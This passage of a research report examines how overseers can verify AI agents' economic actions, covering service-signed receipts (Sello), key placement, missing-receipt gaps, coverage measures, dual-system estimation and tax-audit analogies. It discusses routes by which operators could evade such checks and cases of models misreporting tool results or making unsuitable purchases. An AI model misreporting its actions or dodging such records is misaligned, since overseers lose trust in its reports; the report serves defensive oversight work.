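3. The stationer accepts or refuses the order and writes a receipt.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the result with its own secret key.
5. It sends the encrypted receipt to a public log, which can only add entries and returns a proof that the receipt is there.
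6. Later, the owner hashes the token and searches the log for receipts labeled with that hash. The owner checks each proof and signature, then decrypts the receipt.

The owner's key is inside the signed token so that a compromised agent can't replace it. If the agent could tell the stationer which key to use, a compromised agent could substitute its own, and the owner wouldn't be able to read the receipt. Changing the key inside the token would break the issuer's signature. The signature doesn't help if the operator also controls the issuer.

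| Receipt field | For the paper order |
| --- | --- |
| Agent identifier | A value derived from the token's hash |
| Action type | Placing an order |
| Input hash | Hash of the order the stationer received |
| Output hash | Hash of the stationer's reply |
| Status | Success, error or denied |
| Time | When the stationer says it acted |
| Optional fields | Anything the stationer adds, such as an order number |

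An overseer can hash the order in the agent's log and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the hashes match, the stationer received exactly that order. If they don't, the overseer can't tell whether the price, quantity or address differs. When the log leaves out a purchase, the receipt shows that the agent called the stationer but not what it bought, unless the stationer included that in the receipt's optional fields.

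Receipts need very little processing time. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Each signed and encrypted receipt takes up 467 bytes, so 100,000 of them would need about 47 megabytes, and the owner could verify them in roughly 32 seconds. These tests used a simulated log on the same computer, so they leave out network delays and the overhead of running a public log. The stationer could avoid keeping the agent waiting by answering it first and submitting the receipt afterward.

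Sello works less well when the overseer isn't the owner. A firm that runs its own agent is both owner and operator, and only it can decrypt the receipts. An auditor who knows the token can count the receipts in the log and ask the firm to decrypt them all, but may not know that the agent has a second token. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator's key, though Sello doesn't do this yet.

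The unencrypted part of each receipt contains the token's hash and identifies the service that signed it. Any service that has seen the token can therefore look up which other services issued receipts for it, but can't read the encrypted part of those receipts.

### Who holds the signing key

Many other designs produce signed receipts for agents' actions, but in most of them the key is on the operator's side.

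In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call. If a tool returns three results and the model reports five, the receipt exposes the error. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) has a separate local service sign each call, and *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own key, which the operating system's kernel protects. These designs can catch a model that misreports its work, but they are much weaker against an operator that controls the computer. *CATP* (2026), which also uses local signatures, explicitly acknowledges that its receipts can't prove the host is honest.

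Other designs put the signing key in a gateway between the agent and the services it calls. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt for each decision to allow or refuse a call. Figuera notes that Farley's own software signs on behalf of whoever runs the gateway. If the operator runs it, the operator could sign decisions about calls that never took place. AgentROA, another gateway design, is intended to publish its receipts in a public log, which would establish when a receipt existed but not whether it was true.

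| Who holds the key | Designs | How a dishonest operator could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own software or computer | Basu, Gupta, Zou and colleagues, *CATP* | Sign false entries or skip the signing step |
| Operator's gateway | Farley's software, AgentROA | Sign false entries or send calls around the gateway |
| Receiving service | Sello, x402's optional receipts | Use services that issue no receipts, or collude with one |

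Sellers that accept x402 payments can already turn on signed receipts. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, the seller's server signs an offer with the price before payment and a receipt after delivery. The receipt contains the address of the purchased resource, the payer's wallet, the network and the time. It doesn't contain the amount, and it includes the blockchain transaction's hash only if the seller changes the default setting. An overseer should want the hash included, because without it, if an agent buys the same price list ten times in an hour, each receipt could match any of the ten payments.

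The bigger difference from Sello is that an x402 seller returns the receipt to the buyer's software and doesn't have to publish it, so an operator can delete the receipt for a purchase it wants to hide. The remaining receipts are still hard to forge, but they don't show that the agent's log is complete.

### When no receipt exists

Sello has a similar problem. If the agent buys from a seller that doesn't issue receipts, the owner sees the same log as if the agent had bought nothing. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which applies receipts to tests of AI agents, states more generally that no receipt system can detect transactions that never reach the witness.

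Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services issue "heartbeat" receipts every few seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. A gap in the receipts would suggest that someone had interfered. But the operator might be able to block the heartbeats, and an agent could buy something elsewhere without interrupting them.

Another approach is to treat a missing receipt as a failure. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that checks the saved evidence for a message between two organizations' agents. If the policy requires a receipt signed by the receiver, the program rejects evidence without one, even if the sender's log shows that the message went out. The program can't find a message that nobody presents for checking.

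For purchases, a payment record can fill part of the gap. *Cedulon* (Dogru, 2026) proposes that the payment rail sign a list of every payment from one account in a stated period. An auditor then checks that every payment on the list has a receipt and that every receipt has a payment. If the list has 190 payments and the auditor has receipts for 150 of them, the other 40 are breaks that the auditor can investigate. Under Dogru's rules, the auditor must call the result conditional unless they have obtained the rail's public key from a trustworthy source and decided which period the list must cover.

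The main receipts in Dogru's design come from the paying side, and the seller's signature is optional. Showing that no payment is missing therefore depends mostly on the payment rail's list, which doesn't cover a second account or actions that involve no payment.

### One valid receipt versus all of them

A log's proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that a search returned every receipt for the agent. If the log contains 20 receipts for the agent and the log's operator returns only 10, all 10 will pass every check.

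Figuera describes three ways an owner's search can miss receipts. The log's operator may withhold them, the search index may not include them, or the owner may search the wrong log. The index problem is already a practical one because Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its example, may not support searches by token hash without extra software.

Sello's first version doesn't guarantee that a search of the log finds every matching receipt. There are three possible fixes. The log operator could sign a statement that the results are complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs. Downloading the whole log works even if the log operator is dishonest, but it takes a lot of resources.

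The losses at each stage multiply. Let *i* be the share of the agent's calls for which services issue a receipt, *p* the share of those receipts that reach a log and *r* the share of logged receipts that the search returns. The overseer sees receipts for this share of all calls:

*i* × *p* × *r*

With invented values of 80%, 98% and 95%, the result is about 74%. Better searching can't raise the result above *i*, so adoption by services matters most.

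Some receipts may also be for calls that never happened. A service can collude with the operator and sign them, or a thief can forge them with an honest service's stolen key. Sello rejects receipts that reach the log after the key's owner has revoked the key. It uses the log's time because a thief could backdate a receipt. Forged receipts logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

A service might also sign the same event twice. Sello therefore counts receipts as one event if they match on the service's key, the token, the action, both hashes and the time to the second. This could cause false breaks for fast agents. If an agent makes 20 identical price lookups in one second and gets the same answer each time, its log will have 20 entries but the receipts will count as one.

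### Why services don't issue receipts, and what could change that

Figuera wrote in May 2026 that no service had adopted Sello and none had a reason to, because there was no legal requirement, commercial pressure or demand from users. The service would do the work, while the agent's owner would get most of the benefit. A receipt could also hurt the service. If a stationer signed for ten boxes and shipped eight, its customer would have good evidence of the shortfall. Competitors could also count how many receipts each service publishes.

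Technical effort is a smaller obstacle. The project's documentation, reproduced on the Pkg Stats page *sello*, shows that a developer can add receipts to a tool with a few lines of code. But the systems for managing services' identities in real use aren't finished.

Sellers might offer signed receipts for use in disputes, but buyers have more reason to ask for them. A receipt is good evidence against the seller that signed it but much weaker evidence in the seller's favor, because the seller could sign it after sending an empty file. x402's documentation therefore goes too far when it says that signed receipts prove delivery. The documentation also suggests that customers could attach receipts to reviews as proof of purchase. This might help honest sellers attract business, though an operator that controls both sides of a sale could produce such reviews too.

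Payment terms could give operators a stronger incentive to choose sellers and tools that provide outside evidence. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a system for settling agents' obligations that would release an agent's fee only on outside evidence that the agent can't write. In one example, the merchant ships exactly what the agent ordered, but a manufacturer's or catalog's record of the item's wattage shows that it doesn't meet the requirements. The merchant's receipt would not have revealed this.

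*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) applies a similar rule to damage caused by agents. Customers can receive automatic compensation if the provider of the affected tool signed the evidence, or if someone can independently reproduce it. If only the operator vouches for the evidence, it goes to review. Insurers could adopt the same rule and charge operators less if their agents mostly use services that issue receipts.

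Figuera also hopes for a legal mandate and points to the EU's AI Act, which sets logging rules and requires those who deploy high-risk systems to keep the logs for six months. But these duties fall on the companies that make or use the AI system, so the stationer would not have to sign anything. The record-keeping duty in the US Senate bill also falls on the agent's side.

Card networks may be better placed to change sellers' behavior, because merchants already have to follow their rules to accept cards. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that agent payment protocols provide signed evidence only where the merchant has adopted them. A network could require merchants to sign checkouts and receipts for all orders from agents. This would help most with purchases that already leave a card record, but it wouldn't cover free API calls or payments outside the card system.

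## Which economically relevant actions leave an outside record

Card networks can set rules only for purchases made with their cards. An agent also compares suppliers, answers customers and gives advice, and much of that work leaves no record that another party could show an overseer. The share of the same agent's actions covered by outside records can therefore be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on which actions are counted.

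### Four kinds of trace

| Trace | Examples | Who could supply a record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Card payments, bank transfers, filed orders | A bank, broker or seller, with an entry for each action |
| Partial | Batched payments, API calls billed monthly, emails | A payment company, API provider or mail provider, often only as totals or for a limited time |
| Related party only | Deals inside one platform or between one operator's agents | A company under the same control as the agent |
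| None | Internal analysis, offers not made, rejected suppliers, advice, unpaid favors, work by a locally run model | Nobody |

An action leaves a full trace if an independent party records it separately, in enough detail to match that record to the agent's log. An order for paper paid for by card qualifies because the card issuer and the stationer both record it. So does an order to buy 50 shares, since a broker normally records the order even if the agent cancels it before it is filled. If an agent files a tax return, the tax authority has its own copy.

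When an action leaves only a partial trace, coverage depends on what the overseer can obtain. An overseer could pair every price lookup in a Circle batch by getting the individual authorizations, but couldn't pair any from the balance change alone. The office agent might also email a customer a promise of a 5% discount, which may create an obligation. The customer has the full text, but the overseer won't know to ask for it if the harness left the email out of the log and the firm deleted its own copy.

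Some platforms run both the agent and the marketplace. In May 2026, Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping site Taobao, so that one system handles everything from the recommendation to after-sales service, according to Global Times' *Alipay App launches major AI agent interface to facilitate online services*. Alipay (2026) had announced in February that Qwen users could order food and drinks by chat and pay through its AI Pay. A café that fills such an order presumably has its own record of it, but an overseer trying to learn why Qwen recommended that café would have to rely on Alibaba's records.

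When one operator's agents trade with each other, the payments can be fully recorded while the only record of what was sold comes from a related party. Ling and colleagues describe a cluster of 337 wallets that made 31.6 million x402 payments to one recipient and none to an outside seller. The payments averaged about 1.3 cents, and 98% of the recipient's income went back to the wallet that had funded the cluster. Only someone inside the cluster would know what, if anything, the payments bought.

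### Decisions, favors and advice

Before ordering paper, the office agent might go through a saved list of ten stationers and reject seven because their prices look high. Those seven never hear from the agent, so they have nothing to record. If the list is out of date and one of the seven is now the cheapest, the card statement will still show an ordinary purchase from Northside Paper. If the agent had visited the seven websites, their server logs would record the visits but not why it rejected those stationers.

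Offers an agent doesn't make are just as hard to find. If a sales agent gives some customers a 10% discount and never mentions it to others, the customers who missed out have no message to show anyone.

Agents could also trade favors without exchanging money. For example, the office agent might tell a data seller's agent what a competitor has bid, and a week later the seller's agent might move the firm's request to the front of the queue. Even if a mail provider has both messages, neither has to refer to the other.

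Whether a decision leaves an outside record also depends on how the operator runs the agent. The provider of a hosted model may store the messages in which the agent compared the stationers, but there is no such provider if the model runs on the firm's own computers.

Advice is probably the most common of these cases. When a person asks an assistant which printer to buy and then orders it, the shop has a record of the sale but usually not of the advice. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, a Salesforce analyst says that one in five shoppers now starts searching in an AI tool, but only about 8% have let an agent buy something. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay.

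Salesforce also forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, or 21% of the total, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). "Influence" is a loose term, and the forecast relies partly on market assumptions. Still, these figures suggest that AI currently affects far more spending through advice than through purchases it makes itself.

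Some advice leaves a partial trace, because a shop's website can record that a visitor arrived through a link in an assistant's answer. Adobe counts such clicks. On Cyber Monday 2026, visits from AI services to US retail sites were up 91% on the year before and were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Adobe didn't publish the share of all visits or revenue that came from AI.

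Another analytics company, Quantum Metric, found the opposite pattern in the five days before Cyber Monday. According to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), 3.01% of visits from AI led to a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all retail visits. Neither company's click data can include shoppers who read an AI's advice and then type in the shop's address.

### Deciding which actions count

An overseer needs a fixed list of what counts as an action before calculating any share of actions. Keita and Homan (2026) define a useful rule for this in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, a paper mainly about proving that scientific experiments ran as reported. Their "designation" *D* selects the actions an agent must account for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. For each selected action, the record must establish which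 agent acted, what the inputs and outputs were, and where the action came in the sequence.

The same rule can set the denominator for coverage. Let *D*(*x*) be 1 if action *x* counts and 0 if it doesn't. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the action leaves an outside record good enough to pair with the log, and 0 otherwise. If *w*(*x*) is the action's weight, then:

coverage = Σ *D*(*x*) *w*(*x*) *r*(*x*) / Σ *D*(*x*) *w*(*x*)

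Weighting every action equally measures coverage by count. Weighting actions by the amount of money they move measures it by value, and weighting them by their effect on the outcome measures it by consequence.

The overseer should choose *D* before the period begins. Otherwise, the operator could wait to see which actions have good records and count only those. In K-Veritas, Keita and Homan's software, a server signs the designation at the start of each session. Zhao similarly requires that a claim about an agent specify the actions and period it covers before anyone reaches a verdict.

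The designation also has to define a single action. An agent might buy paper with one call to a checkout tool or with 30 clicks in a browser. If every click counts as an action, the share of actions with an outside record falls from one in one to one in 30, even though the purchase is just as well documented. It is better to count the purchase once, however the agent makes it.

Keita and Homan's examples are all events that a harness can detect, but a model can reject a supplier in its reasoning without calling any tool. The operator could add a "reject supplier" tool and instruct the agent to call it for each rejection, entering the supplier's name and the reason. K-Veritas could then log each rejection and have an outside service sign the log.

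This would give the overseer a better log but not an independent account of the rejections, because the recording software runs alongside the agent. The model might also reject a supplier without using the tool.

### A month with 10,000 actions

Suppose the office agent runs on a model on the firm's own computers and takes 10,000 actions in a month:

- 60 payments by card or bank transfer, for a total of $12,000
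- 940 other calls to outside parties, such as price requests and emails
- 9,000 internal steps, such as reading files and comparing quotes

| Which actions count | Number | Share with a payment record | Share with any outside record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All actions | 10,000 | 0.6% | At most 10% |
| Payments and other outside calls | 1,000 | 6% | At most 100% |
| Economically relevant actions | 400 | 15% | At most 65% |
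| Payments | 60 | 100% | 100% |

The 400 economically relevant actions are the 60 payments, 200 of the other outside calls, such as emails that promise a discount, and 140 of the internal steps, such as decisions to reject a supplier. Choosing the 340 non-payment actions takes judgment, so two careful overseers could reach different totals.

The upper limits assume that every outside party keeps a usable record of every call. If 700 of the 940 calls appear only as monthly totals, at most 3% of all actions have an individual outside record. Switching to a hosted model could raise that figure. If the provider stored every message, most of the 10,000 actions might have some outside record.

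Outside records cover nearly all of the money moved. If one internal step also credits another department with $60 for paper it gave up, and only the firm records this, outside records cover $12,000 of the $12,060 that moved, or 99.5%. Payment records cover only 0.6% of the agent's actions, however, so an operator and a critic could truthfully give very different figures for coverage.

Totals from real payment data also depend heavily on which transfers are counted. On the blockchain, an x402 payment looks like any other transfer of the same technical type, because the web request that makes it an x402 payment happens elsewhere. Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million transfers of this type on Base, worth $772 million. For their main figures, they counted only those sent by known x402 facilitators, which removed 2.5% of the transfers but 94% of the money.

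### Counting by consequence

In the same invented month, the agent spent $8,000 of the $12,000 on desks from a furniture company. It had turned down equally good desks from another supplier for $5,000 because the agent's saved notes included a preference for familiar names. That decision cost the firm an extra $3,000. The agent's only other mistake was paying a $200 invoice twice.

The bank's records would reveal the double payment, but no outside record contains the rejection. If each action's weight is the loss it caused, coverage by consequence is:

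200 / (3,000 + 200) ≈ 6%

It makes more sense to assign the $3,000 loss to the step where a different choice would have avoided it than to the payment for the desks. By the time the invoice arrived, the firm owed the money, and an honest bookkeeper would have paid the same $8,000. Assigning the whole loss to the payment, when the money left the firm, would raise coverage to 100% because the bank recorded that payment.

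This measure is the closest to what a business owner cares about, but it is also the hardest to calculate, because the overseer has to know what the rejected desks would have cost and whether they were as good. A rule set in advance would help, such as comparing each purchase with the lowest quote available that day for the same specifications. Even so, consequence figures will always be rougher than counts or dollar totals.

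Tests suggest that shopping agents could often make poor purchases whose payments look ordinary. In November 2026, Visa published results for 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. The models had to find out what a simulated customer needed, and to buy nothing if no product was suitable. They failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase.

In about 23% of all runs, the model bought something that didn't meet the customer's needs, or bought without learning enough about those needs. If these had been real purchases, the bank and the seller could have recorded every one accurately. Another 20% or so of runs failed without a purchase and would have left no payment record.

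Some purchases in failed runs may still have suited the customer, because Visa designed the benchmark to fail lucky guesses. The best models passed 82.2% of their runs, so the problem may also shrink as people stop using weaker models. Visa has not yet extended the tests to checkout and payment.

### What agents use their tools for

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to a count of what agents do. The company had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. Finance, e-commerce and several other fields each made up no more than a few percent. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

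These figures are relevant to coverage by count because they suggest that payments are a small share of tool calls, as in the invented month. They don't set an upper limit on that share, because a software agent may buy computing time and a purchase with a right of return may not count as irreversible. The sample also gives more weight to long tasks, since a coding job with 200 file edits has 200 chances of being selected and a single purchase may have only a few.

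As the model provider, Anthropic had a record of every call in the sample, but it couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and some calls may have been tests. It also couldn't reliably link separate calls into one agent's session. The data doesn't include locally run models.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied the tools themselves. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software and data. A language model then sorted them by what they let an agent do:

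| Type of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Searching the internet | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Working through a research question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These percentages don't measure the share of agents' actions that leave an outside record. Action tools include ones that edit files on the firm's computer, where nobody outside sees the change. They exclude internet search tools, which are classed as perception even though the search company may log every query.

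Downloads are also a weak proxy for use. They count installations of packages called MCP servers, and Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool in the package. Stein had data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Zhao points out that an agent's configuration shows only what it could do, so finding out what it did requires a record of the run.

The number of public MCP servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, according to the study. This count misses some ways to pay, since an agent with a general browser tool can fill in a checkout form. General-purpose tools made up about half of downloads by the end of the period, and Stein says this method can't classify what agents do with them.

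### How much money agents move

Payment volumes can help in estimating coverage by value, but most published figures count all payments through a particular system, whether or not an agent made them. For example, Visa's adjusted x402 total is $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handled about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks.

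Visa's totals for the two systems give average payments of about 14 cents and 22 cents, although Visa says the average on both is a fraction of a cent. That description may fit a typical payment, since a few large payments probably account for much of the money. If so, an overseer could cover most of the value by checking very few transactions.

Hodge uses two tests to estimate agents' share of x402 spending. Under the looser test, a payer counts as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount. The stricter test also requires activity over several months and either a listing in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Hodge puts agents' spending in 2026 at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

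That range fits the stricter test, which attributes about $154,000 to agents over roughly 16 months. The looser test attributes about $1.9 million. Both tests could miss a real agent that buys the same price list every day, because the amount it pays never varies.

There is no public total for agent payments by card. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief executive said on its third-quarter earnings call that these payments were in their "early days" and not yet significant, though they were growing every week. Shopify said that orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend were 6.6 times the previous year's, etailment reports. Without the previous year's number, this doesn't show what share of all orders came through AI channels.

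The largest figures come from China. In February 2026, Alipay reported more than 120 million AI Pay transactions in one week. By late May, Alipay (2026) put the total since launch at 300 million. That one week accounted for about 40% of the late-May total, which looks more like a surge than steady use.

Alipay didn't give the total value of these payments or say how often the agent chose the product rather than placing an order the user had dictated. All 300 million would count toward coverage of payments, but perhaps far fewer toward coverage of agents' purchasing decisions.

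### What the data can bound

No published study directly measures what share of agents' actions leave an outside record. Anthropic and Stein study agents' calls and tools but don't check whether anyone else recorded the resulting actions. The x402 studies use blockchain data, so they include only payments that have an outside record and can't show how many actions left none. Stein names agents' share of total transactions as a question for future research.

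The x402 data do give rough limits on the share of money that went to sellers whose records might be independent of the payer. On Base, the limits that Ling and colleagues put on genuine trade work out at about 0.4% and 46% of the money. Even the lower figure isn't a strict minimum, since some links between payers and sellers may have gone undetected. Coverage by sellers' records could be lower still, because an independent seller may not keep a usable record of each call.

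A direct study would need to start with a complete inside record, like the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept for coding agents. Researchers could fix a designation, draw a random sample of the actions it selects, and ask the outside parties for their records. If 300 of 500 sampled actions had usable records, the estimate would be 60%, plus or minus about four percentage points. The result would apply only to operators that agreed to take part, and their agents may use better-documented services than most.

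## Estimating what neither record shows

Reconciliation finds actions that are in only one of two records, but an agent may also have taken actions that are in neither. An overseer can estimate how many by using the overlap between the records or by investigating a random sample of the agent's work in much more depth than usual.

### Dual-system estimation

Census officials use the overlap between two counts to estimate how many people they missed, a method called dual-system estimation. After a census, the U.S. Census Bureau (2021) runs a separate survey and matches the people in it to the people in the census. From the number of people in both, only in the census and only in the survey, it estimates how many were in neither. The bureau has relied on this method since 1980, according to the U.S. National Academies.

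Suppose an agent's log for one month contains *n*₁ = 900 actions, the outside records contain *n*₂ = 800, and *m* = 720 of the logged actions are paired with actions in the outside records. The overseer wants to know *N*, the total number of actions.

The method assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that an action in one of them is no more or less likely to be in the other. Of the 800 actions in the outside records, the log contains 720, or 90%. Under independence, the log should also contain about 90% of all the agent's actions. The National Academies give the same reasoning for the census, where the share of surveyed people who match the census estimates the share of all people whom the census counted. In symbols:

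*m*/*n*₂ = *n*₁/*N*, so *N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

The two records together contain 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different actions, so the estimate implies that 20 are in neither.

| | In the outside records | Not in the outside records | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the log | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Not in the log | 80 | 20 (estimated) | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The estimate also depends on accurate pairing. If the program misses 36 of the 720 real pairs, *m* falls to 684 and the estimate rises to about 1,053. If the log contained 90 invented purchases, *n*₁ would rise to 990 and the estimate to 1,100. An overseer should therefore resolve as many breaks as possible before using the formula.

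### Where independence fails

Some actions are easier to record than others, and this alone can make the estimate too low. Suppose an agent makes 500 card purchases and 500 small API calls. The two records are independent within each group, but both capture a much larger share of the purchases than of the API calls.

| | Actual number | In the log | In the outside records | In both | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
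| Card purchases | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 | 500 |
| API calls | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Combined | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 410 | 854 |

The combined figures miss 146 actions because an action in one record is more likely to be a card purchase, and so more likely to be in the other record too. Estimating each group separately solves this here. Census statisticians do much the same by dividing the population into groups whose members should have similar chances of being counted.

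The two records also stop being independent if the operator uses the outside records to complete its log. In the first example, suppose the operator adds the 80 actions that appear only in the outside records. The log now has 980 actions, including all 800 in the outside records, so the formula gives 980 × 800 / 800 = 980. The estimate of missing actions drops from 20 to zero, although the same 20 actions are still missing from both records.

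The estimate fails worst when some actions can't appear in either record. Suppose the agent from the first example also rejected 300 suppliers in its reasoning, without calling a tool or contacting anyone. The log still has 900 actions, the outside records have 800 and the overlap is 720, so the estimate stays at 1,000. The true number is 1,300. Of those, 320 are in neither record, 16 times the formula's estimate.

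The usual measure of statistical uncertainty gives no warning. The approximate standard error of the estimate is:

√(*n*₁*n*₂(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*)/*m*³) ≈ 5

An overseer might therefore report a total of 1,000 actions, plus or minus about 10, and be wrong by 300. Putting the rejected suppliers in a separate group doesn't help, because the formula for that group gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. A third record would help only if it could capture some of them.

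An overseer may have a better check for money. If an account started the month with $5,000, received $10,000 and ended with $3,000, then $12,000 left it, whatever the log contains. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (National Academies, 2023) describes how the Census Bureau similarly compares its count with a population estimate built largely from records of births, deaths and migration. Supplier rejections and advice have no such balance to check against.

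### Random audits and the US tax gap

Tax authorities also have to estimate activity that may appear in no record, such as cash sales that a business never reported. The US tax gap is the difference between the tax owed and the tax paid voluntarily and on time. Johnson, a former chief data officer of the IRS, puts the gap at about $696 billion for 2022, or 15% of the tax owed, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. About $539 billion of it came from people and companies that filed on time but reported too little tax.

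Estimates for individual income tax, the largest part of the gap, start with audits of a random sample of returns. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that ordinary audits would bias the estimates because the agency selects returns that look risky, and these contain more misreporting than average. An overseer who investigates only breaks in an agent's log has the same problem. The results may show which breaks are serious, but not how often the agent misreports its actions overall.

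Even a thorough audit misses some income. The IRS corrects for this with a statistical model called detection controlled estimation. Roughly, the model separately estimates how much income a return left out and how likely the examiner was to find it. If some examiners consistently find more than others on similar returns, the others are probably missing something. The IRS then weights the corrected results to represent all taxpayers.

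The misreporting rate is the net amount misreported divided by the amount that people should have reported. It depends heavily on whether anyone else reports the income:

| Outside check | Example | Misreporting rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party report and tax withholding | Wages | About 1% |
| Third-party report without withholding | Interest and dividends | About 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting | Some sole proprietors' income | About 55% |

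These are still the latest rates, but they come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. For its 2022 estimate, the IRS assumed that people misreported each type of income at the same rate as before, and updated only the amounts. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the next update was due in the fall of 2025 and still hadn't appeared by November 17, 2026. The $606 billion in that title is what remains of the 2022 gap after late payments and enforcement.

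Random audits can miss errors too. The IRS warns that a small sample of people with very high incomes may miss the few returns with enormous errors. The agency also can't fully measure misreporting that involves digital assets, partnerships or foreign activities.

The rates alone don't prove that third-party reports make people honest, because wage earners and business owners differ in many other ways, and a business owner's return leaves more room for mistakes. Field experiments provide better evidence.

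### Threatening audits in Denmark

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the rates at 0.3% and 37%. About 95% of income came with a third-party report, so the overall rate was low:

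0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

By this calculation, the 5% of income without an outside report accounted for nearly 90% of the evasion. The true share could be higher, because even thorough auditors may miss cash that nobody recorded.

The earlier audits and the threat letters both led people to report more of the income that only they could report. Neither had a detectable effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported, presumably because there was little evasion left to stop.

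A low overall error rate for agents could similarly hide a high rate among the small share of their actions that have no outside record. The overseer should report the two rates separately.

### The paper trail in Chile

Value-added tax makes some sales harder to hide than others. In Chile, a firm pays 19% on the difference between its sales and its purchases. A shop that buys paper from a wholesaler wants a receipt because the purchase reduces its tax, and the receipt also records the wholesaler's sale. A consumer who buys the paper from the shop gets no deduction, so they have little reason to ask for a receipt.

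In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether this paper trail reduces evasion. The Chilean tax authority sent about 102,000 randomly chosen firms a letter suggesting that they might be audited, and sent nothing to about 306,600 others. The letters raised the median firm's monthly tax payment by 7.6%. About 37,000 other firms received a letter that either praised tax compliance or described the authority's website, and neither version raised the median payment significantly. The increase therefore seems to come from the threat of an audit rather than from receiving official mail.

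Pomeranz then looked at firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, and compared each reported amount with the amount for the same month a year earlier.

| Reported amount | Does the buyer usually want a receipt? | Change in share of firms reporting an increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales to consumers | No | +1.33 percentage points |
| Sales to other firms | Yes | +0.12 points, not significant |
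| Purchases from suppliers | Yes | +0.16 points, not significant |

Sales to other firms leave a paper trail, which makes evasion easier to prove in an audit. If firms had been hiding the same share of these sales as of sales to consumers, the letter should have had more effect on sales to other firms. It had much less effect on them, which suggests firms were already reporting them more honestly. The comparison is within the same firms, so differences between large and small businesses can't explain the result. But firms might have thought the letter was aimed mainly at consumer sales, which Pomeranz couldn't test directly.

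A second experiment tested how the paper trail spreads enforcement. From 5,600 small firms suspected of evasion, the tax authority chose half at random and warned them of an upcoming audit. It later identified 2,829 trading partners of firms in both halves. The warning raised the share of suppliers declaring more tax than a year earlier by 4.28 percentage points, but had no significant effect on customers. This is consistent with the firms' incentives, since a firm that expects an audit has more reason to demand receipts from its suppliers. Only about 27% of the firms were audited, partly because of an earthquake, though the two halves remained similar.

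Most Chilean firms kept their purchase records in handwritten books, which the tax authority could see only during an audit, yet the records seem to have discouraged evasion. An overseer of agents may therefore benefit from outside records without collecting all of them, provided the operator believes someone might ask for them. The possibility of a request has to be credible, however, and the effect of the letters on the median payment faded over about 15 months.

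### Corrected revenue and new costs in Ecuador

Outside records had a less encouraging effect in Ecuador. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied nearly 8,000 notices that the tax authority sent to firms in 2011 and 2012. Each firm had reported less revenue than appeared in other records, such as its customers' purchase lists and its credit card sales. The notices asked firms to correct returns they had already filed, so any changes would reflect differences in reporting rather than in actual business.

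In the first round, firms were told only that there was a discrepancy. In the next two, they were also given the revenue figure that the authority had calculated.

| | First round | Later rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms notified | 3,136 | 4,857 |
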